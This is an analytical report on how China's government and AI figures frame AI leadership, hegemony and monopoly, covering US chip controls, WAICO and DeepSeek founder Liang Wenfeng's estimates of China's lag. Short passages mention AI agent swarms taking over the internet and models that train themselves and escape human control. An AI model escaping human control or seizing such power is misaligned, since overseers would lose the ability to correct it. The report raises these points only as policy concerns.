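# How China's government and AI experts frame AI leadership, hegemony and catching up

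## What China means by AI leadership and by hegemony

The Chinese government's official policy is both to oppose any one country dominating artificial intelligence (AI) and to have China lead in it. When Chinese diplomats attack "technological hegemony", they mean a state using its lead in technology to hold others back, and they nearly always have the United States in mind. When planners in Beijing write about leadership in AI, they mean anything from being first in the world to no longer needing American chips. Whether the two positions are compatible depends on what the terms mean and who is using them.

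### Who speaks for China

Xi Jinping, the president and head of the Communist Party, sets the official position. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told a Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and that became the wording for officials to follow. Plans matter because they contain instructions. The State Council, China's cabinet, addresses its AI policies to ministries and provincial governments. The national legislature adopts the five-year plan, which China Briefing, a guide for foreign investors, describes as binding.

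The foreign ministry writes mostly for foreign readers. Its texts state official positions but do not direct anyone's budget. State media repeat the official line and sometimes go beyond it. For example, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) states that China "is a global leader in AI development". This is the news agency's description and does not commit the government to anything.

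People and organisations outside the state are still subject to official influence. They include Liang Wenfeng, founder of the private AI company DeepSeek, who speaks for himself and his firm, and Concordia AI, an independent safety organisation that reports on Chinese research and opinion. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of outside specialists, Johanna Costigan argues that government signals show companies, investors and the press how far to go in talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

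### Hegemony as an accusation

The Chinese word for hegemony is *baquan*. In ancient China a *ba* was a lord who dominated rival states by force, and *baquan* is still pejorative. A Chinese official who speaks of American *baquan* is making an accusation, whereas an English-speaking scholar can call the United States a hegemon and mean only that it is the strongest power.

The longest version of the charge is Xinhua's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), published on 20 February 2023. Transcend, a website, quotes it as the foreign ministry's own text, while China Daily (2023) credited it to Xinhua and reported that the ministry's spokesman, Wang Wenbin, had endorsed it. Either way, the ministry approved of it. The Chinese title, preserved in a bilingual copy of *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), combines three *ba* words: *baquan* (hegemony), *badao* (domineering behaviour) and *baling*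 (bullying). In its introduction, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* accuses the United States of acting to "pursue, maintain and abuse hegemony". Hegemony here therefore means both a position a country can hold and a way of behaving.

One of the paper's five chapters deals with technology, under the heading "Monopoly and Suppression". As China Daily's text of *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) has it, the United States tries to deter other countries' scientific, technological and economic development, and does so through "monopoly power, suppression measures and technology restrictions". The writers begin with intellectual property, and say that Washington used the 1994 trade agreement on the subject to force American standards on weaker countries. They then turn to Japan. American pressure in the 1980s, including retaliatory tariffs, produced a semiconductor agreement after which, they say,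 the Japanese share of the market fell from 50 percent to 10. (They leave out the rise of South Korean chipmakers, who took a good part of it.)

Most of the other examples concern China. The writers list the campaign against the telecoms company Huawei, the nearly three-year detention of its finance chief in Canada, and sanctions lists that include more than 1,000 Chinese companies. They add visa limits on Chinese students in high-tech subjects, controls on AI and biotechnology, and American lobbying of the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chips and related equipment. They see technology pacts such as the "chips alliance" as attempts to preserve American hegemony under the name of democracy. The list ends with American electronic spying on allies as well as rivals.

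"Monopoly" and "hegemony" usually appear together in this literature. When the first Trump administration promoted its "Clean Network" programme to keep Chinese firms out of telecoms and cloud services, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused it of protecting America's "technological monopoly and hegemonic position", as China Media Project records. Monopoly here means exclusive control of a technology or its supply chain, and hegemony means how a state uses that control.

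### What China wants for itself

China's main AI targets are in three documents. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) and *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) are both from the State Council. The second, usually called AI Plus, is about using AI across the economy. The third document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026 and which is available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

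| Document | Goal words, in translation | Kind of aim |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2017 plan, for 2030 | "world-leading levels"; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Leading the world |
| State Council, AI Plus, for 2027 and 2030 | Adoption of new smart devices and AI agents above 70%, then above 90% | Use at home, with no world rank |
| EUCLERA, 15th Plan, science and technology in general | "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" | Being among the leaders |
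| EUCLERA, 15th Plan, computing | "an independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem" | Self-reliance |

The 2017 plan is the most ambitious of the three. In it, the State Council aimed for China to draw level with the world's advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. It wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". It also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

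Translation makes the 2030 goal sound a little firmer than it is. The word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal could be to become "a major AI innovation centre", which is still a goal about rank. In an English summary of the same document, *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the goal is for China to be "generally" world-leading by 2030.

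AI Plus uses the phrase "take the lead" about bringing AI into six areas of Chinese life, from science to government, and names no country to beat. It also calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and promises help for poorer countries. A later manufacturing policy, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (CSET translation), returns to the goal of global rank by calling for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

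The 15th Five-Year Plan shifts the emphasis to self-reliance. It calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, and for high-performance AI chips and the software to run them. AGI has a modest place in the plan, as something to explore. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, another contributor, points out that officials drafted the 2021 plan before Washington's sweeping chip controls, and finds that the new one focuses much more on security and breaking bottlenecks.

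Triolo's reading is correct but incomplete, because China wanted home-grown chips before the export controls. In 2017 the State Council listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, and it already wanted to take the commanding heights of AI. American pressure made self-reliance urgent, but it does not explain China's ambition to lead.

### The American controls, and the case for them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, built slower versions for Chinese customers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped sales to much of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

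During 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and then allowed them again. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

The latest US restriction covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese firms could use chips without importing them by renting time on chips bought by data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule restricting exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sellers now also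 need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Washington announced it in the week of a planned Trump–Xi meeting. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) notes that the administration was divided over how to regulate such sales.

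American defenders of an AI lead openly use the word "dominance". The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Chorzempa, aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The AI company Anthropic made the argument in political terms in May 2026: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It reasons that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for the technology, and that a Chinese lead would give this power to the Communist Party.

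Anthropic thinks the lead can be held in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It cites an analysis, summarised by The Decoder, that puts Huawei's total AI computing capacity at four percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

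In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown in AI development and warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). But he also held that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. On this view, a slowdown makes sense only if China does not use it to get ahead.

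Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, grants that America cannot stop on its own but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and what China would do if it saw the United States about to gain an overwhelming advantage. These are good questions, and they apply equally to the Chinese plans, which also give no measure of "leading". According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered, without addressing the details, that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" serve no one.

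### Leading without dominating

China's government condemns American primacy in technology as hegemony but aims to reach the top itself, which seems contradictory. The Chinese reply is that the objection was never to strength itself. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a foreign policy white paper from China's State Council Information Office, rejects the idea that a rising power must seek hegemony. On AI, the Chinese argument is that a leading country becomes a hegemon when it withholds what it has instead of sharing it. Beijing offers to lead by sharing through the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Action Plan of 2025 and WAICO, the intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in 2026.

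The definition in the February 2023 paper supports this. Under that definition, the offence is holding back other countries' development, and a country could have the best models in the world without doing so. The phrase "leading or co-leading" also allows for equals, while "unquestioned and unchallenged" does not. Western accounts of the race tend to overlook this difference in wording.

Chinese officials do not keep to the definition, though. In the same chapter, the writers condemn the United States for profiting from its patents and for trying to "solidify its monopoly on technology". There, the offence seems to be having a large lead and charging for it. Occupying the commanding heights is also hard to reconcile with sharing, since the point is to get there before a rival does. The 2017 plan also has an openly military purpose, which is to raise "national defense strength".

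Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and much electronic equipment, are a harder test because China already leads in them. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for China to "continuously strengthen competitive advantages" in them. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry extended its export licensing to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended the extension for a year after Trump and Xi met. The ministry justified the controls on national security grounds. Washington justifies its chip controls the same way, and the 2023 paper dismisses that as "over-stretching". Beijing can answer that it was retaliating, but it still used a lead to restrict others, and the 2023 definition makes no exception for retaliation.

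The planners set no limit on what China may do with a lead in AI. AI Plus comes closest by describing AI as a public good, but it sets percentages and dates for adoption at home and none for sharing abroad. China also published all these goals while it was behind. A country that is behind benefits from a rule against monopoly whether or not it would follow that rule as leader, so China's support for the rule is weak evidence of how it would behave in the lead.

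Better evidence would be China giving away something valuable that it could have kept. Its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closest so far. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina forum, sees a commercial motive for releasing them. When computing power is scarce, he argues, it makes sense for a firm to give its model away and compete on efficiency. Chorzempa adds that the new five-year plan doesn't stop a company such as Alibaba from closing its models.

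## The Chinese government's case against AI monopoly, 2023 to 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States tightened its chip export controls the same month. The case against monopoly takes up one paragraph of the initiative. Few governments would dispute most of the text, which deals with matters such as privacy, discrimination and keeping AI away from terrorists.

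One paragraph of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It says countries should share knowledge and make the technology public "under open-source terms". Without naming any country, it opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI. It also opposes creating barriers and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is diplomats' usual term for sanctions without UN authority.

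As with hegemony in the February 2023 paper, the objection is to holding others back, so it would not apply to a country that had a monopoly but kept selling to everyone. The ministry did not treat monopolies as a central concern. Its launch-day summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), kept the objection to exclusive groups but left out the one to monopolies.

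Another clause, relevant to later criticism, says that suppliers of AI must respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". A foreign chatbot that gave Chinese users information their censors forbid would arguably break this rule.

### Monopoly is the word, not hegemony

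The English texts of the Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan do not contain the word "hegemony". The harsher word appears in the February 2023 paper and the *People's Daily*.

Officials tend to be milder when they speak about AI in particular. In June 2026 a journalist asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about rivalry between China and the United States. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) translates her answer with the wording in its title. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes her as calling AI "not the exclusive domain of major countries", and uses "monopoly" only in the headline. China describes itself as a major country, so her statement, taken literally, applies to China too.

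In August the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, warned against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources. The mention of companies makes the complaint fit the American industry better, since private firms own its strongest models. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had used almost the same pairing in Shanghai a month earlier, when Xinhua quoted him as saying, "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

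The texts are probably restrained because Beijing wants other governments to endorse them, and many of those governments also buy American technology.

### From complaint to offer

By July 2025 the government had shifted its emphasis from what others should stop doing to what China could provide. Premier Li Qiang told that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai that global AI governance was fragmented and needed a framework with broad consensus. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, promised more "Chinese solutions", and offered to work with other countries on open-source software and hardware.

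The conference adopted the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) the same day. All that remains of the 2023 complaint in the Action Plan is a request to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The plan never uses the verb "oppose", which appears four times in the Initiative, and it does not mention exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures.

Most of the plan's 13 points concern building and sharing. Countries should build data centres, clean power and networks, and help the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The plan accepts that some countries lead, and calls on these "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories, run training and help build datasets.

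The commitment to open source has weakened over time. In 2023 Beijing wanted AI technologies made public on open-source terms. The Action Plan refers to "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" but does not define "non-sensitive", so governments can decide for themselves, and Washington would call an advanced AI chip sensitive. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) encourages open source "in a responsible manner", with respect for "the independent choices of enterprises" and for intellectual property. An American company could meet all these terms while keeping its best model closed.

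Xi opened the 2026 conference in person on 17 July with a speech that Xinhua published in full as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). The line about a "solo performance by a single country" got the attention, but a more pointed remark was in effect a reply to Washington's defence of its chip controls. Xi said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Xi also said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always under human control, and that the world must avoid "new historical injustice" in AI.

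The speech came with pledges for the next five years. China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and open application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather-warning system. A thousand training places a year is not many for the whole developing world. None of the pledges is for chips or computing power, which are the hardest resources to get and which China itself is short of.

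### WAICO

On 16 July, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyses the agreement article by article. The members aim to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap in access and deal jointly with risks. Their work covers only civilian AI. The organisation is to match suppliers with buyers among the members, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, encourage open source and promote convergence with the UN's own process. None of these aims or tasks requires members to share models or sell chips, or gives the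 organisation power to inspect anyone.

A Council makes decisions by consensus, with a quorum of two-thirds of its members. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. Magliveras estimates that 13 votes could be enough in a body of 29, but two-thirds of the quorum of 20 comes to 14. Under this rule, no member, including China, has a veto. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments.

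The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that the organisation could start with so few members that a single vote might carry a decision. One vote would not be enough with three members and two present, since both would have to agree, but the general worry is fair.

Twelve of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding members are in Asia and 10 are in Africa, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia also signed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy did. According to India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, no Western or strongly Western-aligned country is likely to join. Magliveras points out that the European Union already has its own binding AI rules and little reason to want others.

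CCTV News's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November there were 38 founding members.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), China's legislature, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision on 6 November. Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to ratify. He still spoke of a "preparatory process", according to Cao and Sun's (2026) Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China's ratification alone cannot bring the agreement into force, so in early November WAICO had members and a headquarters city but had not yet begun work as an organisation.

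### Washington's draft letter

The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, launched in late 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals among partner countries. The US government has also gathered signatures for a broader declaration, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whose signatories commit to "trusted partnership" and "fair competition".

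Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter to the signatories, which Reuters obtained in August 2026. The draft warns against joining "duplicative initiatives" and adds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Countries that signed up to China's framework would lose their place in the American coalition. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* notes that the letter had no date and that officials had not yet sent it. It also notes that the letter names neither China nor WAICO, although the target is hardly in doubt.

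Lin Jian, another foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 19 August that China opposed taking sides and "camp-based confrontation", and that all countries have the right to choose their partners. Lin also called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Chinese observers were blunter in the state media article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), calling the plan a zero-sum manoeuvre that could split the world's AI supply chains.

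The draft letter helps China's case. Beijing complained of "exclusive groups" in 2023, and the letter shows an American official proposing a rule of exclusion. WAICO, by contrast, is open to all states. But the Initiative's charge was obstruction of other countries' AI, and a group can set conditions for membership without obstructing anyone. How much the letter would harm a country depends on what the country loses by leaving the American group, and the charge of obstruction holds if it loses access to chips.

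### The argument in steps

Chinese officials do not set out their case as a formal argument, but put together, the texts come to something like this:

1. AI is a public good. In Xi's words it "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom", so no country has sole title to it.
2. All countries have an equal right to develop and use it.
3. Some countries cannot do so because others shut them out, through exclusive groups, export restrictions and inflated claims about security. That is a political choice, and governments can reverse it.
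4. Countries should therefore share both access to AI and the making of its rules, through the UN and bodies such as WAICO.

The first premise is a moral claim more than a description. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others out. A published open-weight model comes close to this. Chips and electricity do not, because a data centre that one company is using is not available to another. And if AI were a public good in the full sense, nobody could monopolise it and Beijing would have nothing to complain about. (Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek does hold that AI cannot be monopolised.)

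The third premise is true of China, which wants to buy advanced chips, can pay for them and faces American controls. It is less convincing for most of WAICO's members. Washington has dropped its plan to cap chip sales to much of the world, and many of these countries would struggle to build AI even without American restrictions, because they lack money, electricity and trained engineers. The Action Plan evidently recognizes this, since it gives so much space to infrastructure and training. The argument combines two different grievances, and lifting the export controls would settle China's but do little for these countries.

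The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because someone could agree that every country should have a say in the rules and still think that some capabilities are too dangerous to share. Sun came close to this point in August, noting that some AI models "are said to have the capability to attack critical infrastructure". Sun proposed joint work on security but did not say which models a country may rightly withhold.

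### What the critics say

Many critics think that China's diplomacy serves its own companies. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can secure its lead in the technology and give its firms an advantage abroad. They say the spread of Beijing's approach would lower barriers for Chinese exporters of AI models and raise costs for American ones. This is plausible, since it would be odd for China to promote standards that hurt its own firms, but it doesn't make the argument about equal rights wrong. The American government also says openly that it wants the world to run on American chips and models.

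Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, says that WAICO, training and Chinese infrastructure together risk creating a "tech trap", like the debts that some countries ran up under the Belt and Road. The comparison fits some Chinese products better than others. A government that relies on a Chinese-built data centre may find it hard to switch to another provider, but a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can alter it and keep using it whatever Beijing decides. The company may still have to go elsewhere for the next version.

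*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment two months before the signing, argues that China wants global rules that put state control ahead of individual liberty, and would probably use WAICO to agree positions with friendly governments before taking them to the UN. It adds that Chinese models, wherever people use them, might censor content about matters such as the right to protest. Beijing's record gives some support to the claim that it would work outside the UN first. In 2023 it backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, but three years later it founded one, WAICO, outside the UN. Guterres, however, attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

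In a related criticism, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The phrase can have its ordinary safety meaning at the same time, and Xi's speech supports that reading because it deals with monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

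The most awkward criticism for Beijing is that it may impose export controls of its own. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, three leading developers, whether foreigners should be able to download their model weights. Discussions have been reported, but no policy, and the heads of Chinese labs told Asia Society's visitors to the July conference that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. If Beijing did restrict downloads, it would be withholding AI from other countries for its own reasons, which is what it accuses Washington of doing. It could justify the restrictions by citing the qualifiers about "non-sensitive" resources and "responsible" open source.

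Chinese replies to the critics mostly focus on who is represented in AI governance. A commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily*, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), says that governance lags far behind the technology and that developing countries are badly under-represented in governance. Some foreign leaders agree. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping global AI.

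Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing, but that claim became outdated in July. Basu's wider point, that these countries want to deal with China, Europe and the United States alike and also see value in human rights safeguards, has held up better. Signing an agreement that imposes few duties is easy, so it is weak evidence that Brazil or Indonesia shares China's view of the state. Prompt ratification would be a better sign of commitment, but by early November China was the only member Guo mentioned as having ratified the agreement.

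### A lead that nobody withheld

All these texts treat a monopoly as something that countries or companies create by shutting others out. A monopoly could also arise if AI systems came to do most of the research that produces their successors. The laboratory with the best system might then improve faster than its rivals and pull steadily further ahead, without blocking anyone's purchases. The Initiative, the Action Plan, the 2026 conference statement and Sun's remarks do not address this possibility.

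The demand for human control is the closest the Chinese statements come to addressing who would hold power. Chatham House reads the Chinese position as resistance to a form of AGI in which models train themselves and escape human control. The conference statement also calls for leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and fit their models with guardrails. But these passages are about accidents, attacks and loss of control, and don't address who would hold power if AI stayed under control. When American AI executives warned of the dangers in September and called for a slowdown, Guo's reply about fear-mongering and "vicious competition" did not address this question either.

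The remedies have the same limit, because open markets and an equal right to develop AI would help a country that others are keeping out but do much less for one that is free to compete and still falls further behind each month. Sharing the leading models might help such a country. Beijing's 2023 call for open-source terms was a move toward such sharing, but it has since qualified that call.

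## Liang Wenfeng on catching up with American AI

Liang Wenfeng expects AI to speed up its own development, a possibility the government's statements leave out, and he wants DeepSeek to build AI that can do it. He also gives figures for China's lag behind the United States, and his explanation for the lag changed between 2024 and 2026.

Liang set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which already owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. DeepSeek's V2 model started a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024. In January 2025, its R1 model came close to the best American systems with far less computing power and made the company famous abroad. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. The latest major version is V4, from April 2026.

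Liang rarely speaks in public. Waves, a Chinese business publication, interviewed him in May 2023 and July 2024. The third record of his views comes from an online meeting with investors in May 2026, which lasted nearly four hours and was meant to stay private. The host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details such as numbers of chips, but a transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. Gelonghui, a financial site, published the full transcript and noted that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

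李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek told National Business Daily that the meeting took place and the content is genuine. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. The transcript is probably authentic, but its exact wording is unreliable because it reads like speech-recognition output and is full of misheard names. Liang also had a reason to stress how much he needed chips, because he was talking to investors whose money would buy them.

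### From originality to computing power

In July 2024 Liang thought China's main problem was a habit of copying. He told Waves, in the interview translated as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that people talk about a gap of one or two years, "but the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." Most Chinese developers at the time took the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and built products on it. Liang considered Llama two generations behind the best in efficiency. He said that Chinese companies had plenty of capital for innovation but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to innovate.

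Liang cited DeepSeek's V2 model as evidence. A young researcher thought of redesigning attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to those before it, and a team spent months getting the new design to work. It needed 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual design. Everyone on the V2 team came from within China.

Liang also estimated what the lag cost in compute. Even the best Chinese labs, he thought, might need twice the computing power for the same result because of weaker model structure and training methods. They might need twice as much again because they learned less from their data. The two losses multiply:

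2 (structure and training) × 2 (data) = 4 times the compute

In other words, a Chinese lab with the same chips as an American lab would get only the results the American lab could get with a quarter of them. Both factors were Liang's rough guesses, but they show how he saw the problem. Better research could close a fourfold gap like this without more chips.

Liang had also already complained about chip restrictions, which research could not fix. When asked about raising funds, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

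By May 2026, Liang had come to blame computing power for every difference with the United States. He told the investors that it explained the gaps in talent, models and applications. Even the talent gap, he said, came from a shortage of chips, because researchers who can run fewer experiments learn less.

He illustrated this with the size of models. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted in training. Many large models use only some of them for each word they process, and these "active" parameters largely determine how much computing a model needs. Liang put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions. American companies do not generally publish these numbers, so the American figure is his estimate. He said that training a model as large as the American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000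 of Huawei's Ascend 950, not counting chips for research.

Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, most of them just delivered. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its 950 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips at Liang's rate of four to one. He expected software for Huawei's chips to stop being an obstacle within a year, but production to fall short for at least three. His figure for DeepSeek's stock is well below a 2024 outside guess, reported by ChinaTalk, of more than 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, so either the guess was much too high or Liang was leaving something out.

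Liang himself attributes part of the gap with American AI to factors other than compute. When an investor asked about post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, he said the gap there was mainly in high-quality labelled data. In the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, he says the bottleneck is time rather than money or chips, as American labs had started earlier.

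Liang's claims about efficiency changed most. In 2024 he said Chinese labs needed four times the compute for the same result. In 2026 he said DeepSeek was getting comparable results with a twentieth of American compute, though one or two years late. The two claims are closer than they look, because repeating an old result takes less compute for everybody as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, anyone matching an 18-month-old American model would need about a fifth of the original compute. DeepSeek's real advantage would then be about fourfold rather than twentyfold, which would still be a large improvement on the fourfold disadvantage he described in 2024.

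Liang still put AGI ahead of products, promised to keep publishing models and considered a stable team his main asset. Beijing's planners had a different priority, according to Kyle Chan, who told a congressional committee in April 2026 that their goal was to spread AI through the economy, not to achieve AGI.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

Liang's attitude to funding changed along with his diagnosis. In 2024 he had no plans to raise money, and said that if more investment meant more innovation, big companies would have monopolised all innovation. In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang told the investors that he would ideally spend it all on chips within six months, but could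 not buy that many at a reasonable price.

Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, lists the other investments: 10 billion from the internet company Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, and 1 billion from the state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. At that valuation, the state fund's stake is less than 0.25% of the company. Liang had told investors that the government would not give him a cent, which the fund's investment does not strictly contradict, since it received shares in return. The stake is too small to control DeepSeek, but a Chinese company this prominent has to listen to the government whoever owns its shares.

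Liang also said that even all 50 billion yuan would not pay for training a model on the American scale. That sum works out to a million yuan, or nearly $150,000, for each of 50,000 chips, so the price of chips is probably not the whole difficulty. A little later he put it differently, saying that DeepSeek could force through such a training run but could not afford the research that should come before it.

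A second round, for at least another 10 billion yuan, was close to signing when the transcript leaked. DeepSeek then told prospective investors it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was annoyed at reports of his remarks, according to people who spoke to Fan and Li. They added that talks might resume. In August, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reported that he had also postponed plans to list the company on the stock market.

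### How far behind

Liang gave several estimates of the gap with American AI in a single answer, from six months to two years. Zhang settled on 12 to 18 months. His target was to cut it to six months or even three while using a fraction of American compute. He thought DeepSeek might overtake American labs in a few chosen areas, but overtaking them in every area was unrealistic while they had at least ten times the computing power.

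Outside measurements make the gap smaller than he does. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and looks at how long Chinese models take to reach a level that American ones have already reached. It found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14, in data that run to December 2025. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, seven and a half months earlier. (The margins of error are about three points either way, so the match is approximate.)

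The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on its own set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI is not neutral, since its tasks include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But its result is close to the average from Epoch, which has no such mandate.

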